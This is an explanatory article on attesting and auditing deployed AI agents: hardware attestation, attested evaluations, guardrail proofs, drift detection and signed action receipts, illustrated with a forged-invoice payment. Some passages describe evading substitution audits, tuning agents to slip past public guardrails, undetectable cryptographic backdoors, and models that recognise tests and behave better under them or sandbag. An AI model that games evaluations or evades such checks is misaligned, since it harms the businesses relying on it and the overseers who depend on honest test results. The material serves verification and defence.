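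Some models give the same answer to a repeated question more reliably than others. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time when asked again days or weeks later, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6% of the time.

This variation is easy to mistake for a change in the model. In the small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, and another failed a safety test the next day. The paper takes this as a sign of silent changes in the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary sampling would explain one pass and one failure just as well.

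*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes a null test to avoid mistaking sampling noise for drift. The tester draws two samples from the same unchanged model and measures how much they differ. If the invoice agent queries 70% of suspicious invoices, the difference in query rate between two samples of 50 such invoices has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 9 percentage points. Gaps of 10 or 15 points will therefore be common even when nothing has changed. For a shift of 3 points to exceed two standard errors, each sample would need roughly 1,900 invoices.

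### What equal and unequal hashes imply about behaviour

If every relevant part is in the measurement and the hashes are equal, the agent has the same weights, code and configuration as before. Given the same invoice and the same memory, it will choose each action with the same probability, apart from rounding effects. Earlier test results therefore apply to the software that is running now, but they give no information about untested situations. If the vendor tested the agent on 500 invoices in German and English, the first Polish invoice is a new case even if the hash is unchanged.

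Kaplan's main experiment shows how much a test can miss when it covers only one situation. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The tests then measured, for example, whether the model would take more resources than a task needed or comply with harmful requests. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. The answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was switched off.

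If an operator switches reasoning off to save money, the hash of the weights does not change. The measurement therefore has to include that setting, and the vendor has to test the agent with reasoning on and off. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose in small models, so the experiment does not show how often such drift occurs in deployed agents.

A changed hash does not show that behaviour has changed. If the vendor of the invoice agent patches a library that draws page previews, the code gets a new hash, but the agent pays the same invoices as before. Similarly, a new hash for the weights does not show what training took place. In Kaplan's experiment, training on harmful advice shifted behaviour far more than training on correct advice, but either kind of training produces a new hash.

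Quantised copies are another example. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with their quantised copies on standard tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.17% and its quantised copy 77.84%. The two have different hashes, and the hashes would differ just as much if the copy had failed the exam. The models could still give different results on particular invoices.

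If the company stops the agent whenever a hash differs from the approved value, even harmless patches will stop it, and staff may begin to approve new values without looking at them. If the company instead tests each new version before approving it, security patches will arrive later.

A matching measurement shows only that the agent is the same as the approved version. If that version already accepted any claim in small print that the staff had confirmed a new account, a match shows that the agent still has that weakness.

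A newer version of a model may be a worse baseline than the one it replaces. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Over 40 comparisons, the scores moved by 8.00 percentage points on average, compared with 2.22 points in the paper's reference calculation for chance, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. A vendor that updates its reference values with each release therefore has to repeat the tests as well.

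The baseline can also slip gradually. Suppose the company compares each version only with the one before and accepts a drop of up to two percentage points in the share of suspicious invoices that the agent queries. After five updates, that share may have fallen by ten points without triggering an alarm. The company can detect this by also comparing each version with the first one it approved.

### Recognising a model from its answers

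When a provider offers no attestation, the company can still test whether the answers come from the model it is paying for. Cai and colleagues examined several such tests and found that a provider that cheats carefully can pass most of them.

Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a hidden system prompt can change the reply. Training a classifier to recognise each model's style works better. Earlier research told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues tried to separate models from their own quantised copies, accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance.

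They also tried a statistical comparison called maximum mean discrepancy. The auditor collects answers x from the API and answers y from a trusted copy of the model, and computes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here E is an average over pairs of answers, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the API agree in 30 places on average, two from the trusted copy also agree in 30, but an answer from the API and one from the trusted copy agree in only 26. The result is 30 + 30 − 2 × 26 = 8. To judge whether 8 is large, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates. If 8 is higher than nearly all of the shuffled results, the two sources probably differ.

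A provider can defeat this test by using the substitute only some of the time. When a quantised copy produced 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm in about 5% of trials, which is also its rate of false alarms. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Honest providers can fail the test too, because different serving software changes the answers. Cai and colleagues compared several APIs with their own copies of two models, always taking the most probable token. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

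Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, are much more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. But many providers do not return log probabilities. An auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model to identify it rather than only detect a change.

Chauvin and colleagues come close to this sensitivity using only the text of the answers. A model gives each token a score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score, so that each appears half the time when T is very low. If a tiny change to the model raises one score by 0.01, then at T = 0.001 that token becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other, and the other almost never appears.

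The researchers look for prompts with such ties by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. They then resend five of these prompts at regular intervals, three times each. If the model has not changed and each tie is even, the chance that all three answers match is 1 in 4 for one prompt and about 1 in 1,000 for all five. They estimate that hourly monitoring would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average.

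This method found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints examined. It compares an endpoint with its own past, so it cannot detect a substitute that was there from the beginning. It may also raise an alarm over new hardware or serving software, and the alarm does not show whether the change matters for invoices.

Two papers from October 2026 address providers that substitute another model only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers also alter answers, for example with undisclosed system prompts. Such settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas intermittent substitution produces individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. The company reports that looking for these unusual answers detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

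*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, services that pass requests on to models. Its test covers 16 models from 10 families and also estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute. The paper measures false alarms on honest endpoints that use a reference configuration, an easier condition than the range of honest settings in *API-TAIL*.

Tests of this kind give a statistical verdict on a provider's service. They cannot establish which model processed the invoice for 4,200 euros.

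### Repeating or proving the computation

Someone can check an answer by running the model again on the same input. Sokolov explains that the original record must contain the settings that control how the software chooses tokens and the state of the random number generator when the answer began. The second run must also use the same numerical procedure, so that it rounds numbers the same way. Otherwise an honest provider's second answer may differ from its first.

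A checker can also allow for small differences. Chauvin and colleagues mention Token-DiFR, which compares the tokens in an answer with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. They also mention a proposal for GPU code whose results do not depend on how many requests the server processes together.

Regenerating an answer takes about as much computing as generating it the first time. Checking a finished answer can be faster, because the model can process all its tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. The auditor can also repeat just a random sample of requests. If a substitute handles a share s of requests and the auditor repeats n of them, the chance of including at least one substituted answer is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at 5%, 60 repeats give a chance of about 95%. The provider must not know in advance which requests the auditor will choose. The auditor also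 needs the weights, which a provider with a secret model will not give to the bank, so the auditor has to be someone the provider accepts and the bank trusts.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that it cannot later match to different weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. The bank can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. The proof must also cover the random numbers used to generate the answer, because a provider that could choose them freely could generate several answers and prove only the one it preferred.

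The main obstacle is that the provider has to prove an enormous number of arithmetic steps for every answer. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large models as substantial and consider TEEs more promising. In their measurements of a model with 8 billion parameters on a single GPU, using a TEE reduced tokens per second by about 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once. With a TEE, however, the bank has to trust the hardware manufacturer again.

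A proof of inference also covers less of the agent than attestation can. In the forged invoice example, it would show that the committed model received a certain text and produced a request to pay, but not whether the harness had given the model the whole invoice or checked the payment limit before sending the order.

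## Running behavioural tests and guardrails inside attested hardware

A matching measurement doesn't show how the approved version of the agent handles a forged invoice. The vendor may have tested this, but so far the bank has only the vendor's word for the result. Because a test is also a program, a TEE can run it and sign a single report covering the agent, the test and the score. A TEE can do the same for a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and may block them. These reports support the strongest claims about behaviour that attestation can support.

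### From configurations to properties

The idea is more than twenty years old. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) argued that a remote verifier wants to know whether a program obeys a policy, but a signed hash only identifies the program. The verifier then has to trust the vendor's claims about what the program does. It also needs a reference value for every version of the program, and if users can install any selection of ten patches, there are 2^10 = 1,024 versions.

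Haldar and colleagues proposed a trusted virtual machine, a runtime such as Java's that executes other programs. Ordinary attestation identifies the runtime to a remote party by its hash. The runtime then analyses the program's code or monitors what the program does, and reports the findings to that party.

They built two examples. In a file-sharing network, a server sent each computer a small checker that inspected outgoing messages. The checker confirmed that any address a computer announced was its own and that any file it offered existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the checker. The other example was a project that searches for large prime numbers on many volunteers' computers. The server sent tests of speed and arithmetic precision, and the runtime ran them and signed the results. The researchers had no trusted hardware at the time, so their chain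 of certificates began with the operating system.

Sadeghi and Stüble worked on the same problem at about the same time in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. They worried that content providers would accept only a few well-known configurations and so shut out systems such as Linux. In their scheme, a trusted third party evaluates configurations and certifies which have a given property, and the machine then proves only that it has the property. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, describes both proposals as ways to attest a machine without revealing its detailed configuration.

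In the invoice case, an auditor could certify that three versions of the agent all enforce the 5,000-euro limit. The bank would accept any of them, and a harmless patch would no longer stop payments once the auditor had certified the patched version. But someone still has to check that each version enforces the limit, and Sadeghi and Stüble wrote that checking such properties is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. Their scheme leaves this to the auditor, whom the bank then has to trust.

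### Signing a test score

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs tests of machine-learning models inside Intel SGX. A Python script in the enclave reads the model and the test data, hashes both, and computes a property such as accuracy or fairness. The hardware then signs a report containing both hashes and the score. The enclave's measurement covers the script, and the verifier keeps a list of which scripts may make which claims, so a script approved for measuring accuracy cannot certify fairness.

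The models were small, with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. Measuring and attesting an accuracy test added at most 0.35% to its running time. Attesting a single answer added between 39% and 3,955%, because the hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds to produce a report and the smallest model answered in less than one millisecond. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer with it in software. They list the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the timings in the same table work out to 17% to 117%, so they seem to have printed ratios as percentages.

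*Laminator* leaves open how two parties who don't trust each other can run a test together. The vendor of a payment model doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the test invoices because the vendor could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an enclave that both sides can inspect before they send it anything.

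1. The enclave starts from a public image and creates a new pair of keys. Its attestation report contains the public key.
2. The vendor and the auditor each check the report. The vendor then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the test data.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops a malicious model or test program from tampering with the measurements.
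4. The enclave signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, test program and test data to one overall result, and publishes it in a transparency log. This is an append-only log that gives proofs that an entry is included and that earlier entries were not rewritten.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the published statement. With each answer it returns a signed report linking the model, the test result, the question and the answer.

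The last step is to prove that the model in use is one that an auditor tested. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator could prove this in court after an accident.

Their prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. They quantised Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits to save memory and tested it on 500 prompts for each of three tests. On the MMLU exam the quantised model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for an unquantised copy on an ordinary GPU. The unquantised copy also had a larger context size, so quantisation may not explain the whole difference. In the enclave 2.4% of replies were toxic, compared with 2.6% on the GPU, a difference of about one reply in 500.

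The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, and the GPU produced 202. According to Schnabl and colleagues' table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with confidential-computing support to reduce the overhead to about five times.

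The protocol also lets a vendor test a quantised copy and deploy the full model. A separate enclave quantises the full model and certifies that the copy came from it. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's test results as a valid approximation of the full model's. However, the certificate doesn't prove that the two models handle the same invoice the same way, and their own MMLU scores are a reason for caution.

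Keeping the test data secret protects the test, but it also prevents the bank from reading the data. The bank learns that a model with a certain hash achieved a certain score on data with a certain hash. If no test invoice gives notice of a new bank account, the score doesn't measure how the model handles the fraud in the invoice case. The bank has to rely on the auditor to have included such invoices.

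### Covering the GPU and large datasets

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of *Laminator* to large language models. The system runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and its evidence includes the GPU's own attestation. It can attest training, fine-tuning, quantisation, testing, single answers and whole chat sessions. For a test, the evidence contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test data and the score.

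Large datasets are difficult to verify because they stay on a disk that the operator controls, and the software reads records as it needs them. The operator could change a record after it was checked, so the system has to hash each record when it reads it. A TPM register would not work for this, since its value depends on the order of the entries and training software reads records in random order.

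Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, whose value does not depend on order:

MSH = h(record 1 || 1) × h(record 2 || 2) × … × h(record n || n) mod q

Here h is a function that turns a record and its position number into a large number, and q is a large prime. As a small example, let q = 101 and suppose h gives 5, 7 and 11 for three records. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 101, and reading the records in any other order gives the same remainder. Because each record is hashed with its position number, the operator can't return record 3 when asked for record 2 without changing the result.

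The running times depend on how much work each attestation covers.

| Task with Llama-3.1-8B | Without attestation | With attestation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| MMLU test, data in memory | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes |
| MMLU test, data on disk | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes |

For a single answer, hashing the model's 15 gigabytes takes most of the extra time. *PAL\*M* reports an overhead below 11% for common operations in its abstract, but its tables contain values of 11.24% and 11.39%. The paper also calculates these percentages by dividing the extra time by the total time. Dividing by the time without attestation, which is more usual, gives about 13% for both.

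The researchers checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program for proving properties of security protocols. The proof assumes that the processor and GPU work as their manufacturers describe, and does not cover physical attacks.

An evaluation attested this way covers the model, but the bank deals with an agent, which also has a system prompt, tools, a payment policy and stored memories. *PAL\*M* does not include these in the inputs it defines for a test. Users can add their own measurement scripts, so a vendor could write one that loads the complete agent, gives it 3,000 invoices and counts the wrong payments. The vendor would have to state what the agent's memory contains at the start of each test, since stored notes can change which settings an agent chooses.

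Even then, the signature guarantees only that the test program ran on these inputs and produced this score. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model reveals about individual people. Attestation can confirm that the training program used the method, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly. Similarly, if the vendor's script counts a payment to a forged account as correct because the amount was right, the hardware will sign the inflated score.

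### Proving that a guardrail ran

The bank has to decide about today's payment, but a test score only describes earlier cases. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest a check that runs on every response. They consider a developer who advertises a safety filter on an online agent but may have weakened it or switched it off. Users can't inspect the agent because its prompts and design are trade secrets.

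The solution separates the public part of the software from the private part. A wrapper program, f, contains an open-source guardrail, g, and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The enclave measures the wrapper when it starts, and this gives a hash, m. Only then does the wrapper load the developer's private agent, A, which the hardware does not measure. For a user's input x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains the response r = g(x, A). It then requests an attestation report that contains m and a commitment:

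d = Hash(x, r)

The user checks that the signature is valid, that m matches the value computed from the published code, and that d matches the hash of the question and answer. If all three checks succeed, this answer to this question came from software that included the guardrail. The user learns nothing about the agent's prompts. The developer can change the agent at any time without changing m, so the proof gives no information about drift in the agent itself.

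Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The agent can reach the language model only through a small server inside the enclave, so the guardrail can examine every input, tool call and output. The two guardrails they tried were Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by web search.

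The researchers tested the implementation by tampering with it in three ways. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation report in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. This confirms that they connected the hashes and signatures properly, but the trials did not include an agent trying to get around the guardrail from inside the enclave.

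| Step | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response, ToxicChat questions | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response, factual questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34%. This matches the two rows that use ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, but the average of all four rows is 30.1%. The individual percentages are rough because times varied a lot between requests. Producing the attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a typical machine without a TEE that could run the agent. The price is higher mainly because a Nitro enclave keeps its whole operating system and software in memory.

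The measurement doesn't cover the weights of Llama Guard or the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, because both ran on outside services that the wrapper called over the internet. The published code fixes which service the wrapper calls, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine one. But if the service replaced Llama Guard with a weaker model, m would stay the same.

In one version, the agent decides when to offer an attestation, and the commitment omits the question x. A user could then have a valid proof for the answer "Yes, that is safe" without proof of the question.

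### A valid proof for a missed case

The guardrail can run exactly as published and still reach the wrong decision. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe cases. Its precision was 0.59, so 41 of every 100 warnings were false alarms. An unsafe case that the guardrail misses receives the same valid proof as a harmless one.

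A dishonest developer can keep adjusting the agent until its harmful answers get past the guardrail, because the guardrail has to be public for users to compute its hash. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers in wording that the guardrail accepts. The private agent might also attack the wrapper if it can run commands inside the enclave, so Jin and colleagues recommend loading only text prompts from the developer, with no executable code. They warn that a proof of this kind should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

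The value of the proof depends on the kind of guardrail. Llama Guard makes judgements that are often wrong, whereas the checker that Haldar and colleagues sent into the file-sharing network applied an exact rule. An agent's guardrail can do the same. The company's wrapper could compare the account number in each payment order with a register of known suppliers and hold the order if the account is not listed, which would have stopped the payment of 4,200 euros. A person can read those few lines of code and see that no order for an unlisted account gets past them, whatever the model has read or decided.

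The rule works only if the key that authorises payments stays inside the enclave, because otherwise the company's other software could send an order without the wrapper. The register must also be right, and a criminal who persuades an employee to update it defeats the rule. Many of an agent's duties, such as "query any invoice that looks suspicious", need judgement and have no exact rule, so the vendor has to go back to testing for those.

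### How far a clean test result reaches

Suppose the vendor tests the agent on 3,000 invoices in attested hardware, and it makes no mistakes. If the agent's true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

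The vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows about 10 wrong payments in 10,000, which would cost 42,000 euros at 4,200 euros each. In general, n clean tests give a limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million would require about three million clean tests. At the speed of the enclave used by Schnabl and colleagues, 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each take nearly four days, and three million would take about ten years on one machine. A GPU would be roughly a hundred times faster.

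The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the vendor produced the 3,000 invoices from 30 templates by changing names and amounts, the agent may treat all invoices from one template alike. In the worst case, the invoices count as only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 10%.

The tests must also be representative of the invoices the agent will receive. A fraudster looks for wording that works and then repeats it, so an agent that fails on one invoice in 10,000 can fail on every invoice from a fraudster who has found the wording that causes the failure. The 0.1% limit applies to ordinary business and doesn't protect against this kind of fraud.

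Attested test results can also mislead if the vendor can choose which ones to publish. An agent that fails in 0.5% of cases has an 8% chance of passing 500 tests in a row. If the vendor runs the set of 500 tests 20 times, with new invoices each time, the chance of at least one perfect run is 82%. The result the hardware signs for that run will be accurate, but the bank will see only a perfect score unless it has a way to learn about the other 19 runs.

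### What Rice's theorem rules out

Testing leaves gaps, and no program can fill them for every possible agent by examining its code to determine whether it can ever pay an unlisted account. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

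If a perfect checker existed, it could be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops. For any program that has no access to payments, we could build a new program that first runs the original and then pays an unlisted account. The new program would make the payment only if the original stopped, so checking for the payment would show whether the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs.

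The theorem concerns a single checker for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a property of a particular program, such as the wrapper with the supplier register. A checker may also answer "don't know" in hard cases, and an operator can refuse to run any program that gets this answer. Sadeghi and Stüble mention proof-carrying code as a long-term possibility. The vendor would deliver a mathematical proof with the program, and the bank's computer would only have to check the proof.

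Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle for the language model either, because a model that reads a limited number of tokens has a finite number of possible inputs, and in principle somebody could try them all. In practice there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Researchers might still prove useful facts about a model without trying every input, but they would first need a precise definition of a suspicious invoice, which nobody has.

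### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A model's maker could also hide a failure on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a secret trigger.

In one of their constructions, the attacker adds to the model a component that reads certain details of each input as a message and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. A tester without the private key could run tests for years with practically no chance of finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original. For the invoice agent, the trigger might be a particular pattern in the reference numbers.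 An attested test would then produce an excellent score that is accurate for every invoice except those the attacker prepares.

This construction hides the backdoor from people who can only query the model. Someone who can study the model's inner workings might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have another construction whose backdoor remains hidden even from an expert with the weights and the training data, but they proved this only for certain simple kinds of model, not for large language models.

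Their results mean that no number of passed tests can exclude a backdoor if the vendor might be dishonest. They don't mean that backdoors are common, or that an honest vendor's model has one. The rule about unlisted accounts would block the payment even if the model had a backdoor, because the wrapper enforces the rule without relying on the model's judgement.

Attested training can also help, because a vendor can use *PAL\*M* to prove that a known training program produced the model from a known dataset. But in the better-hidden construction, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used at the start of training. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore point out that a check on training must also cover where those numbers came from, for example by having the customer supply them.

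### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test even if nobody has planted a backdoor. Test invoices often have invented suppliers, round amounts and unusually obvious tricks, and a model may have learned during training that these are typical of tests. If it is more careful when it detects them, it will do better in the test than at work. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

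An agent that recognises tests can fail far more often in service than in testing. Suppose it recognises 95% of the test invoices as tests and handles all of those correctly, but makes a mistake on 2% of the invoices it treats as real. Its measured failure rate will be 5% × 2% = 0.1%. In service, where it treats every invoice as real, it will make 200 mistakes in 10,000 payments instead of the 10 predicted by the measured rate. More tests won't correct this, since each new test invoice has the same signs of being a test.

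Schnabl and colleagues cite earlier research on models that deliberately do badly in tests, which would matter if a test were meant to reveal a dangerous ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by international experts under Yoshua Bengio, models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, which makes testing before release less reliable. This finding concerns general-purpose models in safety tests. It is not known how often a payment agent would recognise a test invoice, and a vendor would have to study this for its own agent.

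Attested hardware removes some of the ways to cheat. It can prove that the same software ran in the test and in service, so the vendor can't swap in a more careful agent during the test. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* also hides the test data from the vendor, so the vendor can't train the model on it. But the model has to read each test invoice to answer, so encryption can't hide the invoice from the model.

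Testers can make a test harder for the agent to recognise by copying real invoices, including their layout, spelling mistakes and surrounding e-mails, and changing only the account number. They can also mix these invoices into the agent's daily work and intercept the resulting payment orders before they reach the bank. If the agent fails more often on these invoices than it did in the laboratory, the laboratory score was too favourable.

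## What an action receipt contains, who signs it and how it is checked

The people arguing about the 4,200 euros need a record of that one payment, however well the vendor tested the agent. An action receipt is meant to provide that record in a form outsiders can check without access to the company's systems. Four receipt formats proposed in August 2026 are individual Internet-Drafts, which are still in progress and have no IETF endorsement. A fifth format from 2026, Sello, is a research design with a prototype.

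### A receipt for the payment

The formats name their fields differently and none has exactly this set, but a receipt for the invoice payment could look like this:

| Field | Value for the payment | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | invoice-agent | A name the signer chose |
| Action | bank.send_payment | The tool the agent called |
| Input hash | SHA-256 of the payment order | This amount, account and reference |
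| Output hash | SHA-256 of the bank's reply | This reply |
| Policy identifier | SHA-256 of the payment policy | The rules the signer claims to have applied |
| Verdict | Allowed | The result of the policy check |
| Time | 2026-03-12T10:42:07Z | The signer's clock |
| Previous hash | SHA-256 of the receipt before | The receipt's place in a chain |
| Signature | 64 bytes and the name of a key | Someone with the key signed the fields above |

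The signature makes later changes to the agent's name detectable, but does not show that the name was right to begin with. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) relies on a separate list, the identity manifest, in which the operator states which keys belong to which agent. Without that list, someone checking the receipt learns only that it was signed with a key they trust.

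The input hash covers what the agent sent to the tool, which is the payment order and not the forged invoice. The output hash of an earlier receipt covers the invoice, but only if the agent fetched it with another tool, such as one that reads e-mail, and that call has its own receipt.

A policy identifier can be a name or a hash. A name such as "small-invoices" stays the same when somebody edits the policy file, but the file's hash changes. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies how to hash a policy with several files. The software hashes each file separately, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. If it joined the files first, two files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same hash as two files containing "a" and "bc". If the company publishes the policy files, anyone can recompute the identifier.

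Receipt formats differ most in the verdict. Farley's format has four decisions: allow, deny, hold for approval, and refuse because of too many requests. These describe only the policy check, so an "allow" receipt is not evidence that the agent then paid. A second receipt, issued after the tool returns, records the execution. Toraman's format has seven verdicts, including "blocked", "failed" and "rolled back". Its "executed" verdict covers both orders that the agent's software sent and orders that it only tried to send.

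Toraman's receipts also have a field for the kind of authority the agent acted under. For this payment the value would be "policy", because the company had given standing permission and nobody approved the payee. Another field rates the risk of the action from low to irreversible. The signer chooses both values, and a company's receipts will still verify if it rates every payment as low-risk, whatever the actual risk.

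### Why receipts need a canonical form

Most of the formats write receipts in JSON, a text format for named values. JSON allows several ways of writing the same content. For example, these two lines describe the same payment:

{"amount":4200,"currency":"EUR"}

{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 4200.0}

The two lines contain different bytes, so their hashes differ. If the company's software signs the first line and the bank's software rebuilds the second, the signature check fails even though nobody has changed the payment.

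The signer and the verifier therefore convert the receipt to a canonical form, one agreed way of writing it, before they hash or sign it. Toraman and Farley both use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which sorts the field names, removes the spaces between items, and fixes how to write numbers and special characters.

Letters outside the English alphabet are a common source of errors. A program can write the ü in a supplier's name directly or as the code \u00fc. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) requires the direct form and notes that widely used JSON software differs on this by default. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, also allows ü to be either one character or a u followed by a separate mark for the dots, and the two look the same on a screen. Toraman requires signers to use the single character but forbids verifiers from converting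 a receipt they are checking, because they would then be checking different bytes from those the signer signed.

A forger could exploit some ambiguities in a receipt. A JSON object might contain the amount twice, first as 42 and then as 4200. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the bank's verifier could check one amount while its staff see the other. Toraman and Chueayen both require verifiers to reject such a receipt. Decimal fractions are also risky because programs round and print them differently. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, recommends whole numbers in a small unit, so that 4,200.50 euros becomes 420,050 cents.

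It is hard to specify exactly which bytes to sign. When Michael Msebenzi built an independent verifier for an earlier version of Farley's draft, he found that sections of the draft contradicted each other on this point. The current version resolves the contradiction but still supports two layouts with different signing rules. A verifier that applies the wrong rule will reject genuine receipts.

### Checking a single receipt

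To check one receipt, the bank's verifier confirms that the required fields are present and have the right type. It then rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature with the signer's public key. It can do this offline and without the company's help.

The bank must get the public key, like a chip maker's root certificate, from a source it already trusts, such as its contract with the company or the company's authenticated website. It can't rely on a key enclosed in the receipt, because a forger could enclose their own. Farley calls a signature checked with an enclosed key "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. Sahu and Chueayen include the public key in each receipt, but their verifiers have to compare it with a key they already trust.

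### Altering a chain of three receipts

Suppose the agent reads, pays and files the forged invoice, and its software issues a receipt for each step. The receipts form a hash chain. Instead of SHA-256, this example uses the toy rule above for TPM registers, which multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number for the receipt's other contents, and keeps the last two digits.

| Receipt | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
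|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | 18 | None | 18 |
| 2. Pay 4,200 euros | 42 | 18 | 68 |
| 3. File the invoice | 9 | 68 | 85 |

The second hash is 68 because 7 × 18 + 42 = 168, and the third is 85 because 7 × 68 + 9 = 485. Suppose somebody at the company loosened the payment policy before that day and wants to hide this from the vendor. The second receipt contains the hash of the loosened policy. An employee without the signing key replaces that hash with the hash of the approved policy, which changes the receipt's contents from 42 to 12.

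The signature on the second receipt no longer matches its contents. The receipt's hash is now 38, because 7 × 18 + 12 = 138, but the third receipt still gives the previous hash as 68. The employee can repair the link by changing the 68 to 38, but the signature on the third receipt then fails too, because it covers the previous hash.

An employee who has the key can sign both receipts again. The third receipt's hash becomes 75, because 7 × 38 + 9 = 275, and every check passes.

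| What the employee does | Signature on receipt 2 | Link from 3 to 2 | Signature on receipt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes receipt 2 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Also corrects the link in receipt 3 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Also signs both receipts again with the key | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Sahu gives a real example of the first row, with full hashes and signatures. Changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two receipts makes the signature check fail on line 1 and breaks the link on line 2.

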